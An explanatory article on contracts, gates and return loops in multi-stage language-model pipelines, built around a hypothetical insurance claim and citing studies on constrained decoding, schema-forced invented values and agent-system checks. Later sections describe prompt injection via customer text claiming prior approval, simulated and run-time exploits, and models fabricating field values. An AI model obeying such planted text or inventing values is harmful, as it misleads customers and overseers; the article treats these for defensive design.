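# Boundary contracts and reject-to-previous loops in multi-stage AI pipelines

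## What handoff checks and return loops are

A multi-stage AI pipeline is a program that splits a job into steps and passes the result of each step to the next. A step may be a call to a large language model, an agent that uses tools, or ordinary code. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* calls the simplest version prompt chaining, in which each model call processes the output of the call before it. The job takes longer, but each call has an easier task and makes fewer mistakes.

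In a multi-stage pipeline, a mistake in an early step reaches later steps looking like any other input. Developers can guard against this by checking everything that passes from one step to the next against written requirements for that handoff. When a check fails, the program can send the work back to an earlier step, which then runs again.

Both controls have precedents. Anthropic describes prompt chains with an optional "gate" between steps, and a loop in which one model call writes and another criticises. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) classifies 31 agent systems in particle physics and identifies seven that constrain what one agent or step may pass to the next, for example with a fixed data format.

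### An insurance claim in four stages

A hypothetical insurer settles household claims with a four-stage pipeline, and a language model performs each stage. Extract reads the claim and its invoices and lists the items claimed. Match links each item to a policy clause. Assess computes the payable amount, and Draft writes the decision letter. All figures for this insurer are illustrative.

A customer with a burst pipe claims for five items: flooring at $1,800, cabinets at $950, a dishwasher at $620, plastering at $400 and dehumidifier hire at $230. The customer types the total, $4,000, into the web form. The policy covers everything, with a $500 deductible, so the insurer owes $3,500.

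The dehumidifier invoice is at the bottom of a badly scanned page, and Extract leaves it out. Match links each of the other four items to the right clause. Assess adds them up to $3,770, subtracts the deductible and gets $3,270, which is correct for those four items. Draft writes a letter that itemises four losses and offers $3,270.

The customer is $230 short and gets no explanation, because no stage refused the dehumidifier. Three of the four stages made no mistake. A reviewer who compared the letter with Assess's figures, or those figures with Match's clauses, would find no error. The error shows up only when comparing against something from before Extract, such as the $4,000 on the form.

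### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In the claims pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | One step of a pipeline, with a defined input and output | Match: items go in, items with clauses come out |
| Worker | The model, agent or program that does a stage's work | The language model that reads the invoices in Extract |
| Handoff | The point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input | Extract's list goes to Match |
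| Boundary contract | A written statement of what must hold of the data at a handoff, with a check while the pipeline runs | Every item has a description and a positive amount, and the amounts add up to the total on the form |
| Schema | The part of a contract that fixes form: fields, types, allowed values | The amount is a number; the currency is a three-letter code |
| Invariant | A property that must stay true as work passes through one or more stages | No line item disappears |
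| Gate | The check that applies a boundary contract and decides whether work may move on | Code that sums Extract's amounts and compares the sum with the form |
| Verdict | A gate's answer: pass, reject or cannot judge | Reject, because the items come to $3,770 and the form has $4,000 |
| Reject-to-previous loop | An arrangement in which a rejection at one stage makes an earlier, already finished stage run again | The gate after Assess rejects the total, and Extract runs again |

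A schema would not have caught the missing dehumidifier, because four well-formed items satisfy it as well as five do. Only the invariant, or a total used in its place, reveals that an item is missing. Menzo and colleagues make a similar distinction in physics between an interface schema and what they call a scientific contract, which covers properties such as units and reference frames. They propose that software compare the properties one operation requires with those the previous one provides at every handoff. Their field has no shared framework for doing so yet.

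A gate returns "cannot judge" when the check itself is broken. Suppose the gate after Match looks up each clause in the insurer's policy file. If that file is missing, the gate cannot check the clauses, and running Match again will not restore the file. If Match returns an empty list, the gate should reject it because the work is bad and the worker can redo it. A gate makes a false accept when it passes bad work and a false reject when it rejects good work.

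A return is different from a plain retry. An attempt is one run of a worker followed by one run of its gate. If the gate after Extract rejects the list and Extract tries again, that is a second attempt at the same stage, and no later stage has run yet. If the problem is found only after Assess, then Extract has to run again, and so do Match and Assess, because their results depend on the old list. One such pass is a return round. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a formal treatment of loops with fixed limits, calls the link back to the earlier stage a repair edge. A return round takes more computation than a retry, and it can also undo work that was right the first time.

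### How stage errors compound

Suppose each of the four stages gets 10% of claims wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a claim passes through all four without an error is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so about 34% of claims end up wrong. With ten such stages, about 65% would. To keep wrong claims to 5% in a four-stage pipeline, each stage could get no more than about 1.3% wrong.

Reliability engineers use the same multiplication for any system that works only if every part works. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, uses this "series model" to calculate the reliability of assemblies and systems from that of their components. NIST presents the model for components that nobody repairs, and a pipeline that can't return work to an earlier stage fits that description fairly well.

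The importance of the independence assumption depends on what the 10% measures. If it is a stage's error rate on claims that every earlier stage handled correctly, the 34% holds without the assumption, because the chance of an error-free run is the product of the stages' success rates on those claims. If it is each stage's rate of new mistakes across all claims, the 34% depends on the assumption, which is probably false. A blurred scan or an unusual policy can cause errors at several stages on the same claim, and four stages that run on one model share its weaknesses. The errors are then concentrated in fewer claims. The share of claims that end up wrong could range from 10%, if every stage fails on the same claims, to 40%, if no claim has more than one mistake.

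Clustered errors improve the headline rate but make the checks less effective, since a gate that runs on the same model as the worker may well miss exactly what the worker missed. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the worker and the gate separate objects and prevent the worker from altering the gate, but they note that this does not show the two make different mistakes.

The 34% figure also gives every error the same weight, so a wrong clause number that leaves the payment unchanged counts as much as a lost invoice. It doesn't account for later stages that correct an earlier mistake by chance or make a bad claim worse. The figure is a reason to add checks to the pipeline, but it is a poor forecast of how many letters will be wrong.

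### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Auditors dealt with errors in chains of processing long before language models existed, and their terms also fit AI pipelines. *Information technology controls* (2022), a guide that the Institute of Internal Auditors first issued in 2005, divides controls by what they do about an error. Preventive controls keep errors from occurring, such as a form that rejects letters in a number field. Detective controls find errors that got past the preventive ones. Corrective controls fix the errors that detective controls find, and range from correcting a typing mistake to recovering from a disaster.

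A gate on its own is a detective control under this division. It can detect that Extract's list is $230 short and stop the claim, but it doesn't correct the list, so the customer keeps waiting. The gate becomes part of a corrective control only when its rejection leads to repaired work, through another attempt, a return round or a person who takes over the case.

The labels depend a little on the point of view. A gate that stops a bad list prevents an error in Match, though it is too late to prevent the one in Extract. The information-processing controls in *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) rules for federal managers, include validating data before processing, accounting for transactions in sequence and comparing file totals with control accounts. Comparing Extract's sum with the $4,000 on the form is a small example of the last control.

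Where possible, preventing errors is better than catching them afterwards. The current edition of GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasizes preventive controls. In AI pipelines, the clearest case is constrained decoding, which restricts a model to output that fits a schema as it generates. Menzo and colleagues call the result valid by construction, in contrast to systems that are valid by rejection, where a program checks the output afterwards and returns a diagnosis. Anthropic uses the manufacturing term poka-yoke, or mistake-proofing, for the related practice of changing a tool so that it is harder to misuse. Its engineers had a coding agent that made mistakes with relative file paths after it left its starting folder. They changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped.

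But this kind of prevention works mostly on errors of format. Restricting the format of Extract's output won't make the model notice an invoice at the bottom of a bad scan, so the pipeline still needs to detect errors. According to *Information technology controls*, it is generally most efficient to catch errors as close to their source as possible, because they are then simpler to correct. In the dehumidifier case, if a check right after Extract finds the error, only Extract has to run again, whereas finding it after Draft means rerunning all four stages.

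The guide also warns that corrective processes, such as return loops, need their own preventive and detective controls, because a correction is another opportunity for errors, omissions or falsification. For example, Extract may find the dehumidifier on its second run but miss the cabinets it found on the first. Repaired work therefore has to go back through the gate that rejected it, and through every gate after the stage that ran again.

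Separating the worker from the gate also has a precedent in auditing. *Information technology controls* says organisations should have different people initiate, authorise, process and check data, so that nobody can both make an error and approve it. A pipeline would break this rule if the same model wrote a list and certified it as complete.

### Where the ideas come from

The boundary contract comes from a notation that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. {P} C {Q} means that if condition P holds before code C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. P is the pre-condition and Q the post-condition. If Assess were ordinary code, P might be that every item has an amount and a clause that covers it, and Q that the payable sum equals the covered amounts less the deductible. A programmer could then use the text of the code to prove, once, that the statement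 is true for every claim.

Bertrand Meyer turned this idea into a practical method called design by contract. Each component states what it requires of its caller and what it promises in return, and the program can check both while it runs. A breach points to a bug in either the caller or the component.

Runtime verification, a later field, attaches a monitor to a program to check whether the current run satisfies a stated property, rather than proving that all possible runs do. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a gate as a monitor in this sense, except that a classical monitor works from a property in formal logic, while a gate is usually hand-written code that may itself be wrong.

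Return loops have a different origin from handoff checks. Factories have long had rework loops, in which an inspector pulls a faulty part off the line and sends it back to an earlier station. In the 1990s, Wil van der Aalst developed workflow nets for office processes. These diagrams show tasks and the routes between them precisely enough to check mathematically whether every case can reach the end and whether any task can never run.

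This work on software and workflows assumes that the parts behave in a known way, and an AI worker breaks that assumption. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, a survey of contracts in 40 open-source agent systems, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace Hoare's C with a model call and ask what happens to the post-condition Q. Code does not determine the model's reply, which varies from run to run. Text in the input can also steer the reply, either by accidentally confusing the model or through a planted instruction. Tests only sample the model's behaviour, so they cannot establish what it will do. They conclude that the post-condition of a model call never holds by construction, only where the program checks it.

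That claim is slightly too strong for the form of a reply, since constrained decoding can guarantee the fields and types, but it holds for the content. The insurer can write "list every item" into Extract's prompt, and the model will usually comply, but the instruction doesn't guarantee it. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the contract cannot rely on the worker's compliance and must be a post-condition that something outside the worker's control checks after every run. In the claims pipeline, a few lines of code do this by adding up Extract's amounts and comparing the total with the $4,000 on the form.

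## Writing the contract for a handoff

### Start with form

Code can add up Extract's amounts only if every amount is a number in a known field, so a boundary contract begins with a schema. For Extract's output, the insurer might require a claim number, a currency and a list of items, each with a description and an amount. The currency would be an enumeration, a field that accepts only values from a fixed list.

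A closed schema also rejects any field not on its list. In Omnipy's *Tutorial 7*, a guide to a Python library for checking data, a model adds an invented field, "confidence_bucket", to a record that should hold only a title and a score, and the closed schema raises an error. In the claims pipeline, an invented field such as "pre_approved: true" from Extract could do real damage if a later model acted on it.

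Developers also choose how strictly to enforce types. By default, Omnipy converts the text "7" to the number 7 for convenience, but its guidance is to use strict types where silent conversion could hide a problem. In one of Omnipy's own examples, a repair step replaces a missing score with 0 before the strict check runs, which hides the missing value. If the insurer copied that step, an unreadable invoice would become a $0 item with a valid type.

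A schema needs an explicit way to record that a value is missing. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes fields that hold a value, are explicitly null, or are absent from the output. It counts leaving out a value that the document contains as an omission, and supplying a value that the document lacks as a hallucination. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset that a language model extracted from articles on metal coatings, an absent field could mean either that the article did not report the value or that the model had missed it.

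The better design is a required field that can be null, with a second field for the reason. Some strict modes make every field required anyway, as OpenAI's did when it launched in August 2024, which Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs*. An answer in a developer forum thread, *Need Help with Conditional Optional Fields in OpenAI JSON Schema*, also recommends allowing either the normal type or null.

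The last formal element is a version number. Suppose the insurer adds "mould" to the list of causes while a claim is halfway through the pipeline, so Extract used the old list and Assess expects the new one. A version number in the record lets the gate detect the mismatch. Zheng and Yang (2026) treat contracts as versioned code in *CONTINUITY*, a design for contracts between the components of an agent system. They want long-running work to go through an explicit migration or a fresh authorisation when the rules change.

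### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding enforces a schema while the model is still writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Software translates the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may follow any given beginning.
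2. At each position, it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token from this new distribution, moves one position along and repeats.

Suppose Extract has to fill in the cause of a loss, the schema allows only "water", "fire" and "theft", and the documents don't mention a cause. Suppose also that each value is one token. Without the schema constraint, the model would give "unknown" a probability of 0.60, "water" 0.30, "fire" 0.06 and "theft" 0.04. The mask removes "unknown", so Z is 0.40, and dividing by Z raises "water" to 0.75, "fire" to 0.15 and "theft" to 0.10. The finished record most likely contains "water" and doesn't show that "unknown" was the most probable value before masking.

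The same arithmetic shows that the method can help when the schema permits the correct answer. For that case, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) proves that, with a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, the answer's probability under the constraint is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values along its path. No Z is greater than 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. In the example, the schema excludes the correct answer, "unknown", so its probability falls from 0.60 to zero.

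According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs*, the feature guarantees the form of the output: valid JSON, correct field types and all required fields. Anthropic notes, however, that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists numerical and string-length limits among the constraints the feature does not support, so a rule such as "the amount is positive" still needs a gate.

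No decoder can guarantee that the values are true or that the list is complete. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every field of each reply with a verified answer. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time but got 79.8% of the values right, and only 46.9% of its records were right in every field. A gate that checked only the schema would have missed at least one mismatch in roughly half of those records.

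The best model on each type of source got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Singh and colleagues supplied scans and recordings as text, so these figures don't include errors in reading images or transcribing speech. They also switched off the models' reasoning where they could. The scoring is harsh: it marks "United States" wrong where the key has "American", and marks a correct list wrong if the order differs. The figures therefore probably overstate how often an insurer would get a harmful error, but the gap between form and content is far too large for scoring to explain all of it.

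### Whether format constraints make answers worse

Developers have long suspected that a model reasons less well when it has to write JSON. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats. For the six open-weight models, they compared formatted answers with free-form ones across 144 combinations of model, reasoning task, format and decoding method. Formatting significantly lowered accuracy in 72 combinations and significantly raised it in four.

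Asking for a format in the prompt caused most of the loss, lowering accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the decoder. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. When Lee and colleagues let a model reason freely first and format its answer afterwards, it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with eleven open models. When they kept the prompt and the expected format the same, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that included some knowledge of the task, such as "exactly four letters". They tested those constraints mainly on one simple word puzzle and counted correct answers in an unreadable format as wrong, which favours constrained decoding. Lee and colleagues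 tried to recover such answers before scoring.

The most recent evidence, however, suggests that enforcing a grammar can reduce accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide to testing and running models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on three models, while enforcing the grammar lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The gpt-oss figure is noisy and Llama-3.1-8B is an old, small model, but a 25-point drop is too large to dismiss. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models might lose the most accuracy because they need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid schema forces those steps into fields designed for software.

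It is hard to predict from these studies what a given model will lose, so the insurer should run its own model on a sample of claims with and without enforcement. It should also leave room for reasoning before the answer. Field order matters here because Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones. If "working" is optional and "payable_amount" is required, the model writes the amount before the working.

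### Values invented to fill a required field

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested a situation similar to the example with the unknown cause of loss. It asked thirteen models how people had reacted to a social media post. The models received the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, so any description of the reaction was invented. Usman kept the post and question the same and changed only the answer format.

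| Answers with an invented reaction | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON with required fields and no such option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case, because it almost never invented a reaction when it had another way to answer. Haiku and Opus did well in the last column mostly by breaking the format and explaining in prose why they couldn't fill in the fields. Those answers are honest, but a program that requires JSON handles them as a crash. In a second test, with support calls that nobody had transcribed, Opus returned valid JSON of its own design with the status "insufficient_data". Usman suggests that labs train models to do this.

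An instruction in the prompt was a weak defence. Telling models not to infer a reaction cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%, but when fields were required, it changed nothing for four of the six models in that test. An escape value, such as "insufficient evidence" or null, is better, though not for every model. Usman ran five open models under constrained decoding with one of these values available in every field. In 203 trials, the models used it twelve times for a less important field and never for the three fields that described the reaction.

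Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. For the untranscribed calls, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because the mood field was an enumeration with no escape value such as "unknown". It never invented a quotation, because that was a text field and it could write "no quote available". Usman therefore proposes flagging every required enumeration that has no escape value.

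The inputs were artificial, most cells had 40 trials, and no open model tested had more than 26 billion parameters. Results also varied with the subject: Sonnet invented the crowd's reaction in 90% of trials but refused every time to invent a customer's words. The insurer therefore can't assume that a model that behaved well on one schema will behave well on another.

In the claims pipeline, the risky field is Match's clause number. If Match must choose one of the policy's clauses, it will assign a clause even to an item that none of them covers, so the list needs a "no clause found" value. By contrast, the prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells the model to use the first value of an enumeration when it can't find the real one. That keeps the record valid, but for the insurer it would assign clause 1 to every unclear item. A worker can also misuse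 a value like "no clause found" to get past a gate, so the contract should ask for a reason with it.

### Four kinds of invariant

Beyond form, a contract needs invariants. They differ in what the gate has to compare.

The simplest invariants can be checked using only the record itself. Extract's amounts must add up to the total on the form (1,800 + 950 + 620 + 400 + 230 = 4,000), and Assess's payable sum must equal the covered amounts less the deductible (4,000 − 500 = 3,500). Ordinary code should copy the form's total into the record, because a total supplied by Extract would match whatever list Extract had made. Checking the sum still misses errors that cancel out. If Extract leaves out the $230 dehumidifier and misreads the $620 dishwasher as $850, the amounts still add up to $4,000.

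Every item that enters a stage must either come out again or appear in a list of dropped items with a reason, such as "duplicate of item 2". Code numbers the items after Extract. After Match, it checks that each number appears exactly once, either in the output or in the list of dropped items, and that there are no new numbers. Extract takes pages as input instead of numbered items, so the insurer can require every page of the upload to yield at least one item or appear in a list of pages without any. The badly scanned page would then have needed an entry in that list, which a person could have checked in seconds.

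**Carried constraints.** Suppose a different policy excludes garden equipment and caps each appliance at $500, and Match finds both rules. If Match passes on only items and clause numbers, Assess will pay the full $620 for the dishwasher. The invariant is that every exclusion, cap and condition in Match's output appears in Assess's input, and that Assess records what it did with each. These constraints are easily lost when software shortens a long context. *ContextPipe* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that assembles prompts for long-running agents, keeps them in a section that the software may never compress or drop. Assess may still misapply a constraint it receives. Code can apply a cap exactly, but applying an exclusion for "gradual damage" takes judgement.

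**Provenance.** Each amount in the letter must trace back to a passage in a source document. Zheng and Yang do this for individual fields. Each entry links a field's location in the record to a source's identity and a digest of the value, a short fingerprint that changes if the value does. Software looks up the field, recomputes the digest and compares the two. In the claims letter, $230 would point to item 5 and from there to the line "Dehumidifier hire 230.00" on the last page. Code can confirm that the passage contains the number, but not that the number is the price rather than a deposit. Provenance also doesn't catch omissions. In the faulty letter that offered $3,270, all four itemised losses traced back correctly.

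A contract for Extract's output could combine these elements as follows:

```
contract   extract_output, version 4
record     claim_id, currency (USD or CAD), form_total,
           items, pages_without_items
item       item_id, description,
           amount in cents (or null, with a reason),
           source (file, page, quoted text)
by code    claim_id, form_total, item_id
refuse     any other field
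check      if no amount is null: sum of amounts = form_total
check      each uploaded page is the source of an item,
           or is in pages_without_items with a reason
check      the quoted text is on that page and
           contains the amount, unless the amount is null
```

### Contracts have to fit together

A stage's contract can be sensible by itself and still let through output that the next stage can't use. To prevent this, the post-condition of stage i must imply the pre-condition of stage i+1. Any output that passes the gate then has everything the next stage relies on.

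The null amounts allowed by the contract above cause a problem in Assess, which has to add the amounts up. Match won't reject them first. The insurer could forbid null in Extract's output, but that would again push Extract to invent a number. It is better to send only complete claims to Assess and the rest to a person.

Assess also needs the currency, which Match never uses and might not pass on. Zheng and Yang's version of the rule covers this case. Everything a stage requires must come from the authenticated starting point or an earlier stage, and each contract lists the fields that the stage must leave unchanged. The insurer would put the currency, the deductible and the form's total on Match's list.

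Engineers call this way of reasoning assume-guarantee contracts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies it to agents that call tools. A contract has an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G about the agent. An agent satisfies the contract if everything it can do meets G whenever A holds. The contract is consistent if some agent could satisfy it, and compatible if some environment could meet its assumption.

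Xiao and colleagues check each contract for both properties and search the whole collection for conflicts. The insurer could easily create a conflict by accident, for example by requiring the letter to list every item claimed while forbidding it to mention excluded items. Separating A from G also helps find the cause of a failure. If the policy service returned invalid data, the assumption failed and Assess is not at fault. Xiao and colleagues' contracts cover the order and content of an agent's tool calls, and they describe the work as only a first step towards composing contracts for several agents.

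Only post-conditions that a gate checks count here, so Match's contract can't rely on something that Extract's prompt merely asks for.

### Checking against the source

Errors can accumulate across handoffs even when the contracts fit together. Suppose each stage restates the claimed total, and every gate accepts a 2% difference from the previous stage's figure to allow for rounding and currency conversion. The pipeline has four handoffs, counting the letter's release to the customer. In the worst case, a $4,000 total grows by 2% at each handoff and reaches $4,329.73, which is 8.2% too high, even though it passed every gate. Over ten handoffs, the same tolerance would allow an error of 22%.

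To keep the total drift within 2%, the insurer could cut each tolerance to about 0.5%, but then the gates would reject more good work. Comparing every figure with the $4,000 on the form is simpler, because the limit is then $80 however many stages there are.

Wording drifts in the same way, even when the contract sets no tolerance. "The pipe may have been leaking for some time" can become "possible slow leak" and then "slow leak", at which point an exclusion applies. Each step is a fair summary of the one before, so the change, like the missing dehumidifier, shows up only in a comparison with the original claim.

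So invariants about completeness and faithfulness need the original documents, while those within a record don't. When a stage is supposed to change the figures, the contract has to describe the change. After Assess, the payable sum should equal the form's total less the listed exclusions, reductions under a cap and the deductible. Zheng and Yang apply a similar rule to protected fields, which a component may change only through a declared relation between the old and new values, and with evidence that software can check. In their example, a component replaces a payee's alias with a bank account, and the verifier accepts the account only if a signed entry from a trusted directory links it to that alias.

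### What gets lost at a working handoff

Later stages may need the source as well as the gates. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a pipeline loses because its stages see only the previous stage's output. The study ran 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on the mathematics problem sets GSM-Hard and MATH-500, with 200 problems for each combination of model and pipeline.

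Each pipeline ran in two versions. In the strict version, the first stage receives the problem and each later stage receives only the previous stage's output. In the full version, every stage also receives the original problem. Both versions use the same model, stages, instructions and output length limit. The "decomposition tax" is the full version's accuracy minus the strict version's.

Gemma-3-12B had the largest loss in accuracy, 40.5 points. It solved 55.5% of the MATH-500 problems in the full version of a four-stage pipeline and 15.0% in the strict version. Of the 20 models that ran that pipeline, 17 clearly lost accuracy on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard. Of the 118 main comparisons, 70 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and 54 after a stricter one. Bu and colleagues designated these comparisons as the main ones only after about a third of the result files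 existed, which matters for borderline results but hardly for a 40-point gap.

Much depended on what one stage had to pass on. A condensing instruction asked for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". A preserving instruction in the same experiment added "every relationship stated between them". Across the main comparisons, condensing handoffs cost 15.2 points on average and preserving ones 3.9. In those pipelines the condensing stage also wrote a list and the preserving one wrote prose, so Bu and colleagues separated the two factors in a three-stage pipeline. These are the losses for Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in points:

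| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |

When a stage wrote a list, adding one clause about relationships reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

The other repair is to show a later stage the original problem again. When only one handoff condensed the problem, this repair worked best at the stage after that handoff, on all seven models and both problem sets. For Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing the problem to that stage alone recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points recovered by showing it to every stage. Showing it to the stage before the handoff made MATH-500 results slightly worse on all seven models, although a developer might well try that first because later stages depend on the early ones.

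A longer prompt doesn't explain the gains. Bu and colleagues tested a placebo on GSM-Hard that kept the problem's layout but replaced its words with blanks, leaving at most one word. It had at least 60% of the additional tokens but produced no gain on any of three models. Half of the real problem produced almost no gain. Bu and colleagues did not test whether the strict version could use the same extra computation in some other way.

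Bu and colleagues had registered a rule that a stage would lose accuracy if it had to commit to an expression at once, but not if it could reason step by step. Before running two new pipelines, they registered seven predictions, four of which would decide between this rule and a simpler one. Three of the four failed and the fourth could not be scored. In one of the pipelines, the reasoning stage lost more accuracy than the committed stage on all four models. On Gemma-3-12B, the reasoning stage lost 46.0 points and the committed stage lost 9.0. So a developer can't tell from the instructions alone which stage needs the source, and has to test the stages one at a time.

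The loss may not be the same size on insurance claims. Both problem sets are mathematical, and on a simple word task the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. Larger models may also lose less. Even with the problem visible at every stage, the pipelines scored an average of 7 points below a single call to the same model, so the insurer should have a reason other than accuracy to split the job, such as the chance to check intermediate results.

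None of these handoffs contained an injected fault. The messages were well formed and followed the instructions, but lacked what the next stage needed. The insurer's item list could have the same weakness. "Cabinets $950, dishwasher $620" satisfies the schema and the sum check, but leaves out a note that the cabinet price already includes fitting the dishwasher. The contract should therefore have a field for relationships between items, and Assess should receive the invoices along with the list. In the median case, Bu and colleagues' full version read only about 1.17 times as many tokens as the strict one.

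### Linting contracts and limiting authority

Developers can find some of these problems before the first claim arrives by using a linter, a program that inspects code or configuration without running it. Zheng and Yang built a small one for contracts. It checks that every field and guarantee a stage requires is available from the starting point or an earlier stage. If Draft required a source for every amount and no earlier contract provided one, the linter would report this immediately. Without the linter, the insurer might notice only after a batch of letters had been rejected. A linter could also apply Usman's rule about required enumerations. Because a linter can't examine actual values, Zheng and Yang leave the final decision to the checks at run time.

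The same contracts can restrict what a field may become along the chain. Giving Assess the original invoices exposes it to customer text such as "the adjuster has already approved $10,000". Zheng and Yang assume that such text may lead the model to propose anything at all. Under their rules, authority can stay the same or shrink from one stage to the next, but it can grow only through a separate grant signed by an issuer the system trusts. If the insurer authorises the pipeline to settle claims up to $5,000, summarising or rewriting the customer's sentence cannot raise that limit.

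A similar restriction applies to provenance. A value from an untrusted source keeps that label however many models rephrase it, and no stage may mark it as more trustworthy. The insurer still has to use the customer's figures, and Zheng and Yang allow this through a release, a signed permission for one exact value from one source to fill one field if the value passes a test, such as falling within a permitted range. The insurer could add a rule that a stage may cite only sources registered when the claim came in, so that Draft cannot support an amount with a document that never existed.

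Zheng and Yang tested the design with 2,560 simulated attacks, built from 32 kinds of fault in four areas of work. The complete system let no harmful action through and finished all 700 harmless tasks. A version that checked policy at a gateway and bound the permit to the final action, but did not verify what happened in between, let 65.6% of the attacks through. They also removed individual checks from the complete system. Removing field-level provenance let attacks through in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and area, as did removing the checks on whether each component kept to its contract. Removing the rule against growing authority let none through, because other checks caught the same faults.

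These numbers show that the software enforces its own rules, but not how often real attacks would succeed, because Zheng and Yang designed the faults themselves and no language model took part. The guarantees also depend on trusted components being correct. If the program that reads invoices approves a wrong amount, every later stage will preserve it.

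## Building the gate that enforces the contract

### How strongly a constraint holds

The reliability of a contract rule depends on what enforces it. Weng and colleagues distinguish three assurance levels. A prompt-only constraint appears in the model's instructions, and nothing checks whether the model complied. With a code-checked constraint, the program tests each reply and rejects or repairs any that break the rule. With a capability-bound constraint, the model lacks the means to break the rule.

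Suppose Draft must never send a letter by itself. If the insurer only writes this in Draft's prompt, the rule fails whenever the model makes a mistake or a sentence in a customer's upload steers it. If code inspects Draft's tool calls and refuses any that would send mail, the rule fails only if that code has a bug. If Draft has no mail tool, it can't send a letter.

The insurer should use the strongest level available, but much of its contract can't be capability-bound. For example, taking tools away from Extract won't stop it from overlooking an invoice. The strongest level available for a record's content is usually a check in code, and its value depends on what the code compares.

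### What 496 call sites check

In their survey of 40 open-source agent systems, Weng and colleagues also measured how well the programs enforce their contracts. The systems, which include the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI, contain 496 call sites, where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. Of the outputs at these sites, 48% either determined which operation ran next or ran as code. Nearly three quarters of those outputs never reached a person.

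A missing check leaves no trace in the code, and an analyst who reads the code first tends to inherit its omissions. The study therefore divided the work among four model-based agents with separate contexts:

1. One agent reads the code and describes what the call has to achieve. Each statement must remain true if a developer replaces the prompt, the parser and all existing checks.
2. Another agent sees only this description. It lists ways the call could fail and proposes constraints to prevent them. A constraint counts only if a concrete failure could occur without it, if it rejects no legitimate reply, and if the other constraints don't already imply it.
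3. A third agent sees only the code and lists the constraints that the code enforces.
4. The last agent compares the two lists.

All four agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so separating them could not remove that model's blind spots. Three of the researchers also reviewed the descriptions and expected constraints without access to the code, making 17,428 judgements in all.

The programs failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. When a constraint was unmet, the program usually did check the property, but only for some values or on some paths. Although 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met their whole contract, so counting checks would have made the programs look much better than they were. The median site met a third of its contract. Checks on replies had the most gaps, with 72% of the expected constraints unmet. Programs often checked that a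 reply parsed, but less often that its content was acceptable.

The 5.3% figure is strict because a single unmet constraint disqualifies a site. Other analysts might also have expected slightly different constraints. Most of the 1,697 gaps posed no security threat. Weng and colleagues judged 290 exploitable, and in 114 of those the missing constraint lay on the path to the harm. They traced the 114 gaps to 60 underlying mechanisms and triggered 38 of the mechanisms at run time. Patches of 1 to 366 lines stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and closed 23 completely. Fully closing some of the other 15 would have required judging meaning, which pattern matching can't do.

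The run-time tests used one model and at most ten phrasings of each attack, so they show that a failure can happen but not how often. Twenty-two mechanisms never triggered, 15 of them because the model or its provider's safety layer refused to produce the harmful value. A developer could lose that protection by switching models.

For the insurer, the count of exploitable gaps is probably too low. The screening left out gaps that only made the output worse, so it would have left out a gap that led to a letter offering $230 too little.

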